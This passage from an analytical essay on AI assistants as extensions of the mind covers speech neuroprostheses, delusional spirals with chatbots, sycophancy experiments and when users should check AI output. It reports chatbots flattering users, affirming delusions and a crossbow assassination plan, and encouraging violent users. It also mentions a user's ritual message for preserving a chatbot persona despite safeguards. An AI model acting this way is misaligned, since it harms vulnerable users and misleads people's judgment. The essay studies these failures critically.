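where *a* is the score from the phoneme network, *g* is the score from the language model, and the weight λ is 0.3 in the published system. Raising λ weakens the language model relative to the signal. In the example, halving the model's weight turns its ratio of ten to one into about 3.2 to one, the square root of ten, and "I'm fine" still wins with 51%. At two fifths of the original weight, "I'm not fine" leads with 54%. But the weight applies to every sentence, and a system that mishears one sound in five needs the model for most of them. Weakening it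 enough to rescue one negation would probably spoil many ordinary sentences.

Showing alternatives avoids that problem. The decoder already ranks a list of candidates, so the screen could show the top two whenever they are close in probability and differ in meaning. At 77% and 23%, the user would see both "I'm fine" and "I'm not fine". T15 selects a button by looking at it for between half a second and a second, so choosing would take little time. This works only if the probabilities are realistic. If the language model wrongly put "I'm fine" at 99%, the screen would not show the alternative, even when the user meant "I'm not fine".

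T15's system relies on his confirmation. He sees the decoded sentence, can correct it by gaze or cursor, rates it, and then decides whether to have it read aloud. In the sentences he corrected, he changed 12.7% of the words. He left about twice as many sentences "mostly correct" as he corrected, so even a user who cares about exact wording lets many errors stand, perhaps because listeners can guess the rest. Sentences he marks as correct become training data for the decoder. If he got into the habit of marking slightly wrong sentences as correct, the decoder would learn to treat the wrong words as what he meant. He reported pressing the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences.

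The interface also has a profanity filter, which he can switch on or off. If he couldn't switch it off, the filter would not be faithful to his intention, because it would replace his words with someone else's idea of what he should say.

### Voice without a pause

Some newer systems remove the pause for confirmation. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues turned signals from 256 electrodes directly into a synthetic voice that T15 heard as he spoke. He could change its intonation and sing short melodies. Naddaf (2025) reported that the system also detected which word he was stressing. This matters for fidelity because stress can turn "I'm fine" into a complaint. In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of one participant's brain.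 The universities' announcement by Ellery describes the result as speech in near-real time.

An implant that produces speech immediately can't wait for the end of a sentence to choose the most likely one, and its user can't approve the words before others hear them. Users can only repeat themselves, as other speakers do. Because the output is sound, researchers measure its fidelity by asking listeners what they hear. According to the press report *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*, listeners who had to match recordings of T15's synthetic voice to one of six written sentences were right every time. When they had to write down what they heard without a list, the word error rate was 43.75%. The list ruled out almost everything he might have said, as a language model does for a text decoder. A fidelity score therefore means little unless researchers also report how many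 alternatives there were.

### Words the user did not mean to say

An implant could also fail by printing words that the user thought but didn't intend to say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examined this in four participants, including T12 and T15. When participants imagined saying a word, the motor cortex showed much the same pattern as when they tried to say it, only weaker. For the three participants tested with whole sentences, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance.

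The three participants preferred imagined speech because it takes less effort, so Kunz and colleagues also built a decoder for it. Word error rates ranged from 14% to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary, and from 26% to 54% for the two participants who used a 125,000-word vocabulary.

The researchers then looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. T15 and another participant counted shapes of a particular colour on a crowded screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. An ordinary language model could have produced a rising series without any neural signal, since "four" often follows "three". The researchers replaced it with a model that treated each number independently of its neighbours, so the rise had to come from the neural signal. When they prompted participants to think of something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional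 plausible phrase. They did not publish this output, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had thought.

Their safeguard for implants that decode attempted speech is to train the network on attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and imagined sentences labelled as silence. The network can learn the difference because attempting to speak shifts brain activity in a consistent direction, which they call the motor-intent dimension. On recorded data, the retrained network largely stopped responding to imagined sentences and decoded attempted ones as well as before. They have not yet confirmed this in live use. According to News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the company Paradromics, which is testing a wireless implant with more than 400 electrodes, says its recordings also let researchers tell attempted speech from imagined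 speech and from listening.

Kunz and colleagues required a keyword for implants that decode imagined speech. The system printed nothing unless the user first imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", which few people think by accident. In 80 trials with T12, half of them with the keyword, the system responded correctly in 79. The researchers had set the language model to treat the keyword as equally likely to be present or absent, which matched the test. In daily life, private thoughts would far outnumber messages, so even if the system rarely detected the keyword by mistake, it could still print many private thoughts. The researchers supplied the imagined sentences in the tests of both safeguards, so we don't yet know how well either would keep the system from printing a spontaneous thought.

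### What carries over to a writing assistant

An implant user has usually chosen a sentence before the device does anything. Cheol Jun Cho, who co-wrote the streaming-voice study, said the activity his team decodes comes "after we've decided what to say", Refractor reported. Even at home, where no researcher knows what T15 intended to say, he knows, and he rates the output against an intention the device did not supply.

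A writer using an AI assistant often has no exact sentence in mind. Suppose she wants to turn down an invitation politely, and the assistant suggests "Unfortunately, I have a prior commitment." If she accepts it, that doesn't show she would have written it, so the share of suggestions that users accept is much weaker evidence of fidelity than T15's ratings. Word error rate doesn't help either, because there is no earlier sentence to count errors against, and she may want the assistant to improve her wording, whereas T15 wanted his own words back.

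The bias towards common sentences does carry over. People often decline by citing a prior commitment, so a language model will readily suggest one, whether or not the writer has one. As with Joan's reasons, an evaluator could have the writer list her points beforehand, then check whether the draft drops, adds or reverses any of them. The check should include requests in which her point is unusual, such as declining because she disapproves of the event. For the same reason, alternative drafts help her more if they make different claims than if they cite the same commitment in three different ways.

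An assistant that stores a writer's private notes could put one into a letter when she didn't want to share it, even if the note were accurate and relevant. A rule that notes enter a draft only at her request would leave that decision to her, as the keyword does for inner speech.

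## What should a faithful extension do when its user reasons badly?

If T15 means to say something false, his implant should print it, because the implant plays no part in his reasoning. An assistant that stores notes, weighs reasons and suggests conclusions does take part in its user's reasoning. If it follows her reasoning exactly, it repeats her errors and may build on them. If it follows an improved version, someone has to decide what counts as an improvement, and the more the assistant improves the reasoning, the less of it is hers.

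Keswani and colleagues' standard and the one applied to Joan's assistant both lean towards improving the user's reasoning, since they depend on what she would think or accept rather than on how she reasons now. They work for users who recognise a mistake when they see it, but less well for users with delusions, which the standard American psychiatric manual defines as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

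### Ben's discovery

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In nine of the logs, the user had developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light. Suppose something similar happens to Ben, an electrician who has used an AI assistant for years. He has barely slept for two weeks and believes his equations show that a coil of wire can send signals faster than light. He wrote to a physicist, and when she didn't answer, he took it as a sign that she wants to suppress the discovery. He asks the assistant whether he should quit his job to build the coil.

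An assistant faithful to Ben's actual reasoning would count the physicist's silence as evidence of suppression, because he does. It would count a critical reply the same way, since he would say she was protecting her field. It would pass the test of changing one factor at a time, because its answers would change only when Ben's did. But no reply from any physicist could lead Ben or the assistant to give up the theory. This standard is attractive because nobody has to judge whose thinking needs improving, which protects users whose views are merely unusual.

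A second standard is the reasoning Ben would endorse on reflection. This works well for slips such as a dropped minus sign, which he would want to know about. But he has already reflected for two weeks and has only become surer. The assistant could aim instead for what he would accept after a month of good sleep, but it can't consult that version of Ben and would have to guess. Its best evidence is the notes it has kept. If they show that Ben never trusts a surprising voltage reading until he has repeated it with a second meter, the assistant could remind him of this rule, which he has not applied to his current belief, and ask what would serve as the second meter here.

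The assistant could also go by shared standards of evidence. It would tell Ben that well-tested physics rules out his signal and that scientists leave many letters unanswered. This is the right answer whether or not he accepts it. But the assistant would be substituting other people's reasoning for his, which is what fidelity is supposed to prevent, and it would do the same to a user with a reasonable minority opinion. Shared standards also help little with many personal questions, such as whether Ben was unfair to his brother, which no experiment can settle.

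The assistant should start by reminding Ben about the second meter, because that can correct him while leaving the reasoning his. If he rejects the reminder, the assistant should tell him what the evidence shows and make clear that this is its own assessment, as a collaborator would. None of these standards requires the assistant to praise the theory, even when it helps Ben develop it.

### Delusions that form between a person and a chatbot

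In Moore and colleagues' logs, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of flattery or affirmation, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. These chatbots fell short of even the first standard, because they added confidence that the user had not supplied.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a delusion can be distributed between a person and a chatbot. She imagines a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot's memory of his favourite places. If it lists an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", Otto will search Manhattan for a museum he seems to remember. Osler argues that the error lies in their shared process of remembering, not only in the chatbot's output.

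The error can also start with the user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him he was well trained. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Doctors judged him psychotic, and a court later sentenced him for treason. Osler thinks Sarai helped him store and develop his plans, as a diary might, and also seemed to be someone else who shared his view of the world.

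The second function matters because people use one another to check what is real. Someone who hears a faint ringing asks whether anyone else hears it too. A chatbot's agreement feels like that kind of confirmation, but it is based on the user's own account. Osler describes asking a chatbot how to recover an inheritance that her mother has hidden in Switzerland. The chatbot takes the inheritance as given and suggests lawyers, so its agreement is no evidence that the inheritance exists.

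Osler accepts that much of her argument holds even if Sarai merely influenced Chail. Either way, an evaluator who checked Sarai's replies one at a time for false statements would miss most of what went wrong, because "very wise" is not a factual error. *DelusionEval* (2026) addresses this by testing models on long conversations. It draws 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals and measures whether a model then produces any of 16 associated behaviours. Contemporary chatbots still produced such behaviours. Because the histories all come from people who reported spirals, the test can't measure how often an ordinary conversation leads to one.

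The logs have a similar limit. Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group and left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority human label on about 78% of a checked sample.

Clinical reports raise the question of whether the illness or the chatbot's influence came first. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. But drugs had induced the episode, so the chatbot could at most have reinforced it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that coded messages online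 were guiding him on a mission. During treatment he came to spend most evenings alone with an AI system, and his symptoms improved little. The chatbot may have sustained his beliefs, or he may have turned to it because he was ill. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Nobody knows how common these cases are. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who were ill for unrelated reasons, of whom there would be many in any group that large. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of health records at one large medical centre linked chatbots to worsening psychotic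 symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% involved a first episode of psychosis. This suggests that first-episode patients are more vulnerable only if they made up less than 61% of the centre's psychosis patients overall. The records would also miss patients whose clinicians did not ask about chatbots.

### What agreement does to a user's judgment

Experiments on people without delusions give firmer evidence about cause, though the effects are milder. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts by measuring how common it is in eleven models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were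 in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models still affirmed their actions in 51% of cases.

In one of the study's examples, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. The person had asked because they were unsure. GPT-4o gave them a reason to drop that doubt, whereas an assistant faithful to their actual reasoning would have taken it seriously.

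Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that took one side or the other over eight turns. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

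| Experiment | Participants | Rated themselves more in the right after affirmation | Less willing to repair the conflict after affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | by 2.04 points | by 1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | by 1.53 points | by 1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | by 1.04 points | by 0.49 points |

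Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming replies. The effect of a reply on these judgments did not depend significantly on its tone or on whether participants believed a person had written it. The affirming replies may have had a different effect because they mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

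These experiments compared an affirming AI with one that disapproved of the user, so some of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than affirmation raising it. The researchers did not include a neutral AI, because in their trials people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeing AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two sets of results don't conflict, but the newer results suggest that agreement does less harm when the alternative is neutrality.

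Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an agreeing, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or use no AI. Afterwards, those with the agreeing AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. If the change lasted, it could matter for fidelity, since friends and family often notice when someone is reasoning badly.

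Warning people that an assistant is too agreeable may do little to reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with an agreeing AI. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot a little less than people who saw no banner, but they were not reliably less convinced that they were right or more willing to make amends. The margins of error leave room for a small benefit. The paper suggests changing the model instead, for example so that it asks questions before it validates anyone. This would be closer to asking Ben about his second meter, but the study did not test it.

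Users' approval is a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing AI. Comparing the styles was a kind of reflection, but they tended to choose that AI because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they couldn't see how it affected them later. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective AI 3.66 out of five for respect, against 4.47 for the most agreeable version. Training models on such ratings will tend to make them agree more.

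### A user who means harm

If Chail's plan came from his psychosis, an assistant faithful to what he would have endorsed when well would not have helped him with it. But a lucid man who wants to hurt his former wife may still want to after any amount of reflection, and he may have all his facts right. The assistant's reason to refuse him then has to come from her interests, because neither reflection nor shared standards of evidence would provide one.

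It is more honest to treat the limit as a separate rule that overrides fidelity than to write her interests into the standard by saying that a fully reasonable version of the man would not want to harm her. The second approach would let the assistant refuse in the name of fidelity, but only by crediting him with a wish he doesn't have. With a separate rule, an evaluator could record the refusal as a departure from the user's reasoning, like a profanity filter that T15 could not switch off, and ask whether the harm it prevents justifies it.

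Being part of the man's mind doesn't by itself exempt the assistant from interference, since his arm is also part of him and a bystander may hold it back. Thoughts have more protection than arms because thinking alone injures nobody, so the limit should apply to what the device adds to his power to act. A speech implant should be able to voice an angry threat, since other people can make threats with their own mouths. An assistant could store his angry notes, as a diary would, but it should not supply a route, a date or an assurance that the plan will work. Sarai gave Chail such an assurance. Osler speculates that this confirmation may have helped turn his delusion into action, since people often don't act on their delusions.

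Judging by Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots have often failed to observe such a limit. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. They encouraged the user in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction and chart, though a passage in its results gives 17%.

The same study shows that the limit would be hard to enforce automatically. The AI model that labelled the messages flagged 133 as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them and rejected 51. An assistant that called the police over every flagged message would have been wrong more than a third of the time. Asking the user what he means, or declining to help with one request, does less damage when the flag is mistaken.

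### Can an extension disagree with its user?

Critics may object that an assistant stops being an extension as soon as it corrects its user. Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook without weighing it, but if it contained objections to his reasoning, he would have to weigh them. On this view, an assistant that questions Ben's theory is a separate adviser (A+E in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation), so the goals for a part of the mind no longer apply to it.

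But people's own minds also correct them. Inga might recall that the museum is on 53rd Street and then remember reading that it had moved. Both thoughts are hers, even though they conflict. Otto could write "check any address more than a year old" inside the cover of his notebook. When he follows this rule, he uses the notebook to correct himself, and he endorses the rule as automatically as he endorses any address. A device can therefore disagree with its user and still be an extension if it applies a standard that the user holds. The reminder about the second meter satisfies this condition. The objection does apply to the textbook physics that Ben rejects, so the assistant should present that physics as its own view.

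A user's standing instructions can also come from the delusion. In one of the logs, a user had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations. The user endorsed this instruction as surely as Ben endorsed his rule about meters. There is still reason to give Ben's rule more weight, because he followed it for years on many jobs and it exposed his mistakes, whereas the ritual message was meant to protect one relationship from interruption. But designers would have to build that preference into the assistant, and some users would reject it.

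Self-correction also needs information that the mistaken belief has not already shaped. Osler notes that couples can correct each other's memories of an event they shared. Both of them were there, but a chatbot was not, and she doubts that better safeguards will solve this, because much of what people tell a chatbot about their lives can't be looked up. An assistant can compare what Ben says now with what he wrote last year and ask what would prove him wrong. Beyond that, it has to direct him to something outside the conversation. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* sketches a safer style of reply, in which the chatbot acknowledges the person's distress, offers other explanations without endorsing the false belief, and encourages them to seek help from people. The assistant might suggest that Ben get a night's sleep before he resigns and show the equations to someone who can check them.

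## Should an AI that extends the mind go unnoticed or stay open to checking?

When Ben's assistant asks him what would serve as the second meter, he has to stop and think, and for that moment the assistant loses its transparency-in-use. A designer who wants a tool to be smooth to use and also to correct its user must therefore decide when it should draw the user's attention. That decision may also affect whether the AI can be part of the user's mind, because some philosophers hold that only a tool that goes unnoticed can be.

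### Hammers, canes and chatbots

The idea that a good tool goes unnoticed in use comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the first-person point of view. In Martin Heidegger's example, a skilled carpenter attends to the table she is building and is hardly aware of her hammer as an object. In Maurice Merleau-Ponty's, a practised user of a blind person's cane feels the pavement rather than the pressure of the handle. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, adds a device that turns camera images into vibrations on a blind person's back. With practice, people who control the camera themselves can judge where objects are and reach for them, and they normally stop feeling the vibrations. Some can feel them again if they try, but then they lose their sense of the objects.

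Heidegger thought that a user notices a tool again when it breaks. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, treats this as a matter of degree. An expert driver adjusts to a weak clutch while barely noticing it, but a recurring engine fault forces a mechanic to think about how engines work.

Whether a device can be inspected doesn't depend on whether it goes unnoticed in use. A technician may fully understand a faulty machine that takes up all her attention, and someone may use a smooth app every day without knowing how it works. A device can also go unnoticed in use and still be open to inspection. The two properties conflict only during an inspection, because nobody can examine a device without noticing it.

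Heersmink and colleagues apply these distinctions to the chatbots of 2023. They divide inspectability into knowing what data a model learned from and understanding why it gave a particular answer. ChatGPT and Google's Bard offered little of either. When they asked Bard which online articles it had used to summarise one of Clark's books, it replied that it could not help with that. But both chatbots were easy to use, because the answers were in plain language and a practised user stops noticing the text box. Heersmink and colleagues argue that this ease can lead people to trust answers they shouldn't, though they did not measure the effect.

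A carpenter notices a broken hammer even if she knows nothing about hammers, but a reader notices a false answer only if he already knows enough to recognize the error. In March 2023 ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo had painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, almost three centuries after his death. Bard supported an essay with a nonexistent book, credited to names resembling those of two real philosophers. An expert would notice either mistake, but a novice might not. Current models are unlikely to misdate the Mona Lisa, but the problem remains for any question whose answer the reader doesn't know.

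### The case for tools that get noticed

Wheeler builds his argument around a device that James Kozloski of IBM has patented. This "cognitive assistant" would monitor its owner, learn the patterns of her life and predict what information she needs next. Wheeler imagines one that runs on neural networks and displays its output in her field of vision.

With practice, the wearer might stop noticing the display, as people stop noticing a hammer while using it. The device's ability to assess whole situations wouldn't by itself prevent this, since people are unaware of most of the sorting and inferring that their own brains do.

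Neural networks don't always sort the world as people do. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed this in 2013 with a network that had learned to recognise photographs of cars. When they altered the photographs too slightly for people to notice, the network classified them as not showing cars. Developers can add such images to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, because the problem tends to reappear elsewhere.

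A wearer who doesn't notice the device may act on classifications she would reject and never find out. Researchers once fitted a shopping trolley with a display that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and it changed what shoppers did. Wheeler imagines a successor whose network has learned its own categories and shows them as colours. A shopper who has stopped noticing the colours might go home with a few unhealthy snacks that she believes are good for her. Wheeler is more worried about devices that influence how people classify one another.

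The last step brings in the extended mind thesis. Wheeler starts from the view that a tool must go unnoticed in use to be part of its user's mind. On this view, a device that goes unnoticed meets one condition, though there may be others. If it meets them all, its classifications become the wearer's own. She would unconsciously believe that the snacks were healthy, and other people could judge her for acting on that belief as they would for any other. The error would also be harder to describe as the device's failure because, as with Joan's assistant, if whatever the device concludes counts as the user's conclusion, there is nothing separate for it to be unfaithful to.

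Wheeler concludes that designers should sometimes make smart tools noticeable, so that users can compare a tool's output with their own judgment. He accepts that, on his starting assumption, a noticeable tool is only scaffolding for the mind and not part of it. He does not object to simple tools, such as hammers, going unnoticed.

The argument doesn't establish how common the danger is. Szegedy and colleagues deliberately made images to fool the network, and a shopper's camera would seldom capture one by chance. Differences in how a person and a machine reach a decision, such as the one between Joan's rule about evenings and her assistant's weighted sum, may be more common.

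Wheeler doesn't want a device that interrupts constantly either. The architect Usman Haque proposes that people hold "conversations" with computerised buildings and compare the building's conception of a space with their own, but Wheeler doubts that people usually want their technology to argue with them. He looks for a middle way in the history of the Muzak corporation, which supplied workplaces with flattened versions of popular songs, calm when workers were alert and livelier when they tired. Workers were meant to hear the songs without listening to them. Wheeler wants smart tools to be more like ordinary music, which people do listen to, and suggests the spoken directions of a map application as a possible model. A driver hears each direction and can reject it, but it doesn't disrupt her driving.

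Making a tool usefully noticeable can take more than adding a signal. Wheeler describes a study by Leon Reicherts and Yvonne Rogers of Tableau, a program that lets people without expertise turn data into charts with a few clicks. Tableau will draw any type of chart that suits the kind of data, so beginners can easily make one without knowing which type would be most informative. The researchers added a chat assistant, secretly operated by a person, that prompted users about their choice of chart and guided them. Such an assistant draws attention to itself when the user has a judgement to make.

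### Does noticing a tool remove it from the mind?

Wheeler explores the condition that a tool must go unnoticed to count as part of the mind, but does not defend it. *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* (Smart, Andrada and Clowes, 2022) rejects it. A mechanic can tell that a piston is part of an engine from what it does, without asking about anyone's experience. Some researchers have argued that spiders and slime moulds think partly with things outside their bodies, and we have no access to what a spider notices. If we can decide what belongs to a mechanism in these cases without considering experience, Smart and colleagues see no reason why we must consider it for humans.

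They also imagine an Otto who behaves as before but has no conscious experience. His notebook would explain his walk to 53rd Street equally well. Clark and Chalmers had pointed out that Otto sees the address on a page, whereas Inga sees nothing when she remembers it, but denied that this difference affects whether he has the belief.

When a pen breaks during long multiplication on paper, the person using it notices it, and it stops being part of the calculation. Smart and colleagues argue that it drops out because it has stopped writing, not because the person has noticed it. The example therefore doesn't support the condition that a tool must go unnoticed.

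If they are right, designers can make an AI noticeable without ruling out that it is part of the user's mind, and Wheeler's recommendation no longer has the drawback he accepted. But a noticeable network's classifications could then also count as the user's beliefs, in which case her ability to see and reject them is what protects her.

Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, defends the condition by restating it so that a user may notice a tool, as long as her use of it doesn't depend on attending to it. Imagine a neuroscientist watching her own brain activity on a monitor. She still thinks with her brain as effortlessly as she would if the monitor showed someone else's. Her thinking would stop being effortless only if she used the picture to control her brain, as people do when they learn to suppress their alpha waves by watching them on a screen. Similarly, a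 blind person who has mastered a device that turns camera images into vibrations might stand at a mirror and notice the device she is wearing while still perceiving through it.

One device can also serve several processes at once. Naeem suggests that Tetris players don't attend to a shape on the screen when they turn it to find out whether it fits, but attend to it closely when they steer it into place. The first use could be part of their thinking even if the second is not. Naeem concedes that only further experiments could show whether players do this.

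This version of the condition lets a user think critically about what an assistant tells her, since she can doubt an argument without thinking about the software that produced it. But when she asks whether she or the software wrote a line in her notes, she is attending to the assistant itself, and her use of the line depends on the answer. Whether this removes the assistant from her mind depends on the theory of extension. If minds grow and shrink from moment to moment, as Wheeler allows, the assistant drops out of her mind while she checks it and may return afterwards. If extension depends on how she is disposed to use the assistant, an occasional check changes nothing, just as someone who habitually cycles to work can sometimes take the bus. On both theories, the assistant could be part of her mind if she examined it now and then, but not if she examined it at every use.

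The choice between Smart and colleagues and Naeem therefore has little effect on design, because both leave room for occasional checks.

### Endorsing an answer without thinking

Checking also conflicts with one of the trust-and-glue conditions, automatic endorsement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that users should not accept a language model's output automatically, as Otto accepts his notebook entries, so a model used well fails the classical conditions and is "consulted, not extended". It argues this partly because models are poor judges of their own mistakes. In a 2024 study it cites, models' stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100% whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better at this, but users would need evidence of that before relying on it.

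The conclusion holds for a model whose every output needs checking. It doesn't rule out notes that a user dictated herself, which she can accept without checking even if she checks every new argument.

Clark noticed a similar tension in Otto's case. In 2015 he wrote that the more aware Otto is of how reliable his notebook is, the less it seems to play the role of biological memory, which people seldom scrutinise. Smart and colleagues cite a reply by one of them, Gloria Andrada. She holds that the core functions of a memory are to store information selectively and to retrieve what suits the occasion. Neither function requires the owner to avoid thinking about how reliable the memory is.

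People don't trust all their biological memories equally. Inga may feel sure that the museum is on 53rd Street but unsure when it closes, so she looks up the closing time. Otto's notebook has no such signal, because both entries are written in the same ink. If an AI gave its user an equally useful sign of which outputs to doubt, she could accept the rest without thinking, much as Inga accepts the address.

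Without such a sign, people may trust their own records too much. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words as a memory aid. They were highly confident that a word added later had been on the list all along. The added word resembles a forged entry in Otto's notebook, and an assistant that saves summaries its user never sees could mislead the user in the same way.

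In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of basic human nature, and that recognising this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. If people will always build their tools into their thinking, they need a way of deciding which tools to trust for which purposes. In an earlier paper, Clark, Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos compared mind-extending tools to party guests who should not be "constantly stopped" and asked for identification. Wheeler takes this to mean that such tools must go unnoticed, but the comparison leaves room for checking a few tools without checking them all.

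### What checking costs

Suppose a user consults an assistant 100 times, and five of its answers contain an error. Each error that gets past her costs 30 minutes to put right. A check takes two minutes and catches 80% of the errors in the answers she checks. If she checks *n* answers, and *k* of them contain an error, the total cost in minutes is

*T* = 2*n* + 30(5 − 0.8*k*).

| Policy | Minutes spent checking | Errors that get through | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
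|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 5 | 150 | 150 |
| Check all 100 answers | 200 | 1 | 30 | 230 |
| Check 20 flagged answers that contain 4 of the errors | 40 | 1.8 | 54 | 94 |
| Check 20 answers chosen at random, which contain 1 error on average | 40 | 4.2 | 126 | 166 |

Checking everything takes more time than checking nothing because most checks find nothing. The chance that any one answer is wrong is 5%, so a two-minute check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes. A check saves more time than it takes only if the chance of an error is above one in 12. Checking a flagged answer, where the chance is one in five, saves an average of 4.8 minutes, but checking one of the other 80, where it is one in 80, would save only 0.3 minutes.

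With flags, the assistant would interrupt its user 20 times in 100 and otherwise go unnoticed. This is close to the middle way Wheeler looked for. Under Naeem's condition, the assistant could still be part of her mind if her general disposition is what counts.

The best policy changes when errors do more damage. If each one lost the user more than 50 minutes, checking everything would beat checking nothing. Above 200 minutes, it would also beat checking only the flagged answers, because the one error outside the flags would be worth looking for. Someone who uses the assistant to reword routine emails can rely on the flags or skip checking altogether, but Joan should check every line of an analysis that will decide whether she changes jobs. The calculation counts only the user's own time. If Joan were filling prescriptions, her mistakes would harm a patient, and that harm might not be measurable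 in minutes.

The saving depends mostly on how well the flags pick out errors. In the example, they mark four of the five errors and 16 of the 95 correct answers. If only one of the 20 flagged answers were wrong, the flags would be no better than a random sample, and the user would do better to check nothing. If two were wrong, the total would be 142 minutes, barely an improvement on 150. The example also assumes that the flags take no time or resources to produce, and that errors in flagged answers are as easy to catch as other errors.

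The obvious way to decide what to flag is to use the model's own confidence, but this has two weaknesses. If the model is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, its flags will be no better than chance. And even if its confidence accurately reflects how often it errs by its own standards, that confidence can't show where those standards differ from the user's. The network in the shopping trolley might have high confidence that the snack belongs in its "healthy" category, while the shopper disagrees with how the category is defined.

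Software can flag some errors without relying on the model's assessment of its own answers. It can compare a saved note with the user's original words and flag any line that shortens or rephrases them, which would have caught "dislikes managing people" in Joan's notes. It can look up a cited book in a library catalogue, which would have exposed the book that Bard invented. It can also put the same question in different words and flag the answer if it changes. None of these checks catches every error. A consistent mistake would pass the last one, and so would the weighted sum that the assistant substituted for Joan's rule. To catch that substitution, the software would need a record of the rule and a way to test recommendations against it.

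Inspectability matters because it makes checks faster. Joan can check a shortened note in seconds if the original sentence is one click away. If she had to search through years of conversations, the check might take 20 minutes, much more than the 4.8 minutes that checking a flagged answer saves on average in the example. She would be right not to bother, and the error would stay in her notes. A full account of how the network computed its answer would not help her, because she couldn't use it to tell whether the line is true of her. For a user like Joan, a useful form of inspectability is a link from each claim to something she can judge for herself, such as her own words or a published source. She can ignore the link until an answer is flagged, so it doesn't disturb her in the other 80 uses.

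The 94-minute total also depends on the user checking every flagged answer. Since 16 of the 20 flags are false alarms, she may learn to dismiss flags. If she checks only a random half of the flagged answers, the total rises to 122 minutes. She may also start to assume that every unflagged answer is correct, although one of the 80 is wrong.

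## Do people check an AI they think with?

The user in the last example decided which answers to check and then checked them. In experiments, many people do neither. They accept an AI's wrong answers nearly as readily as its right ones, and asking the AI often makes them more confident.

### Experiments on cognitive surrender

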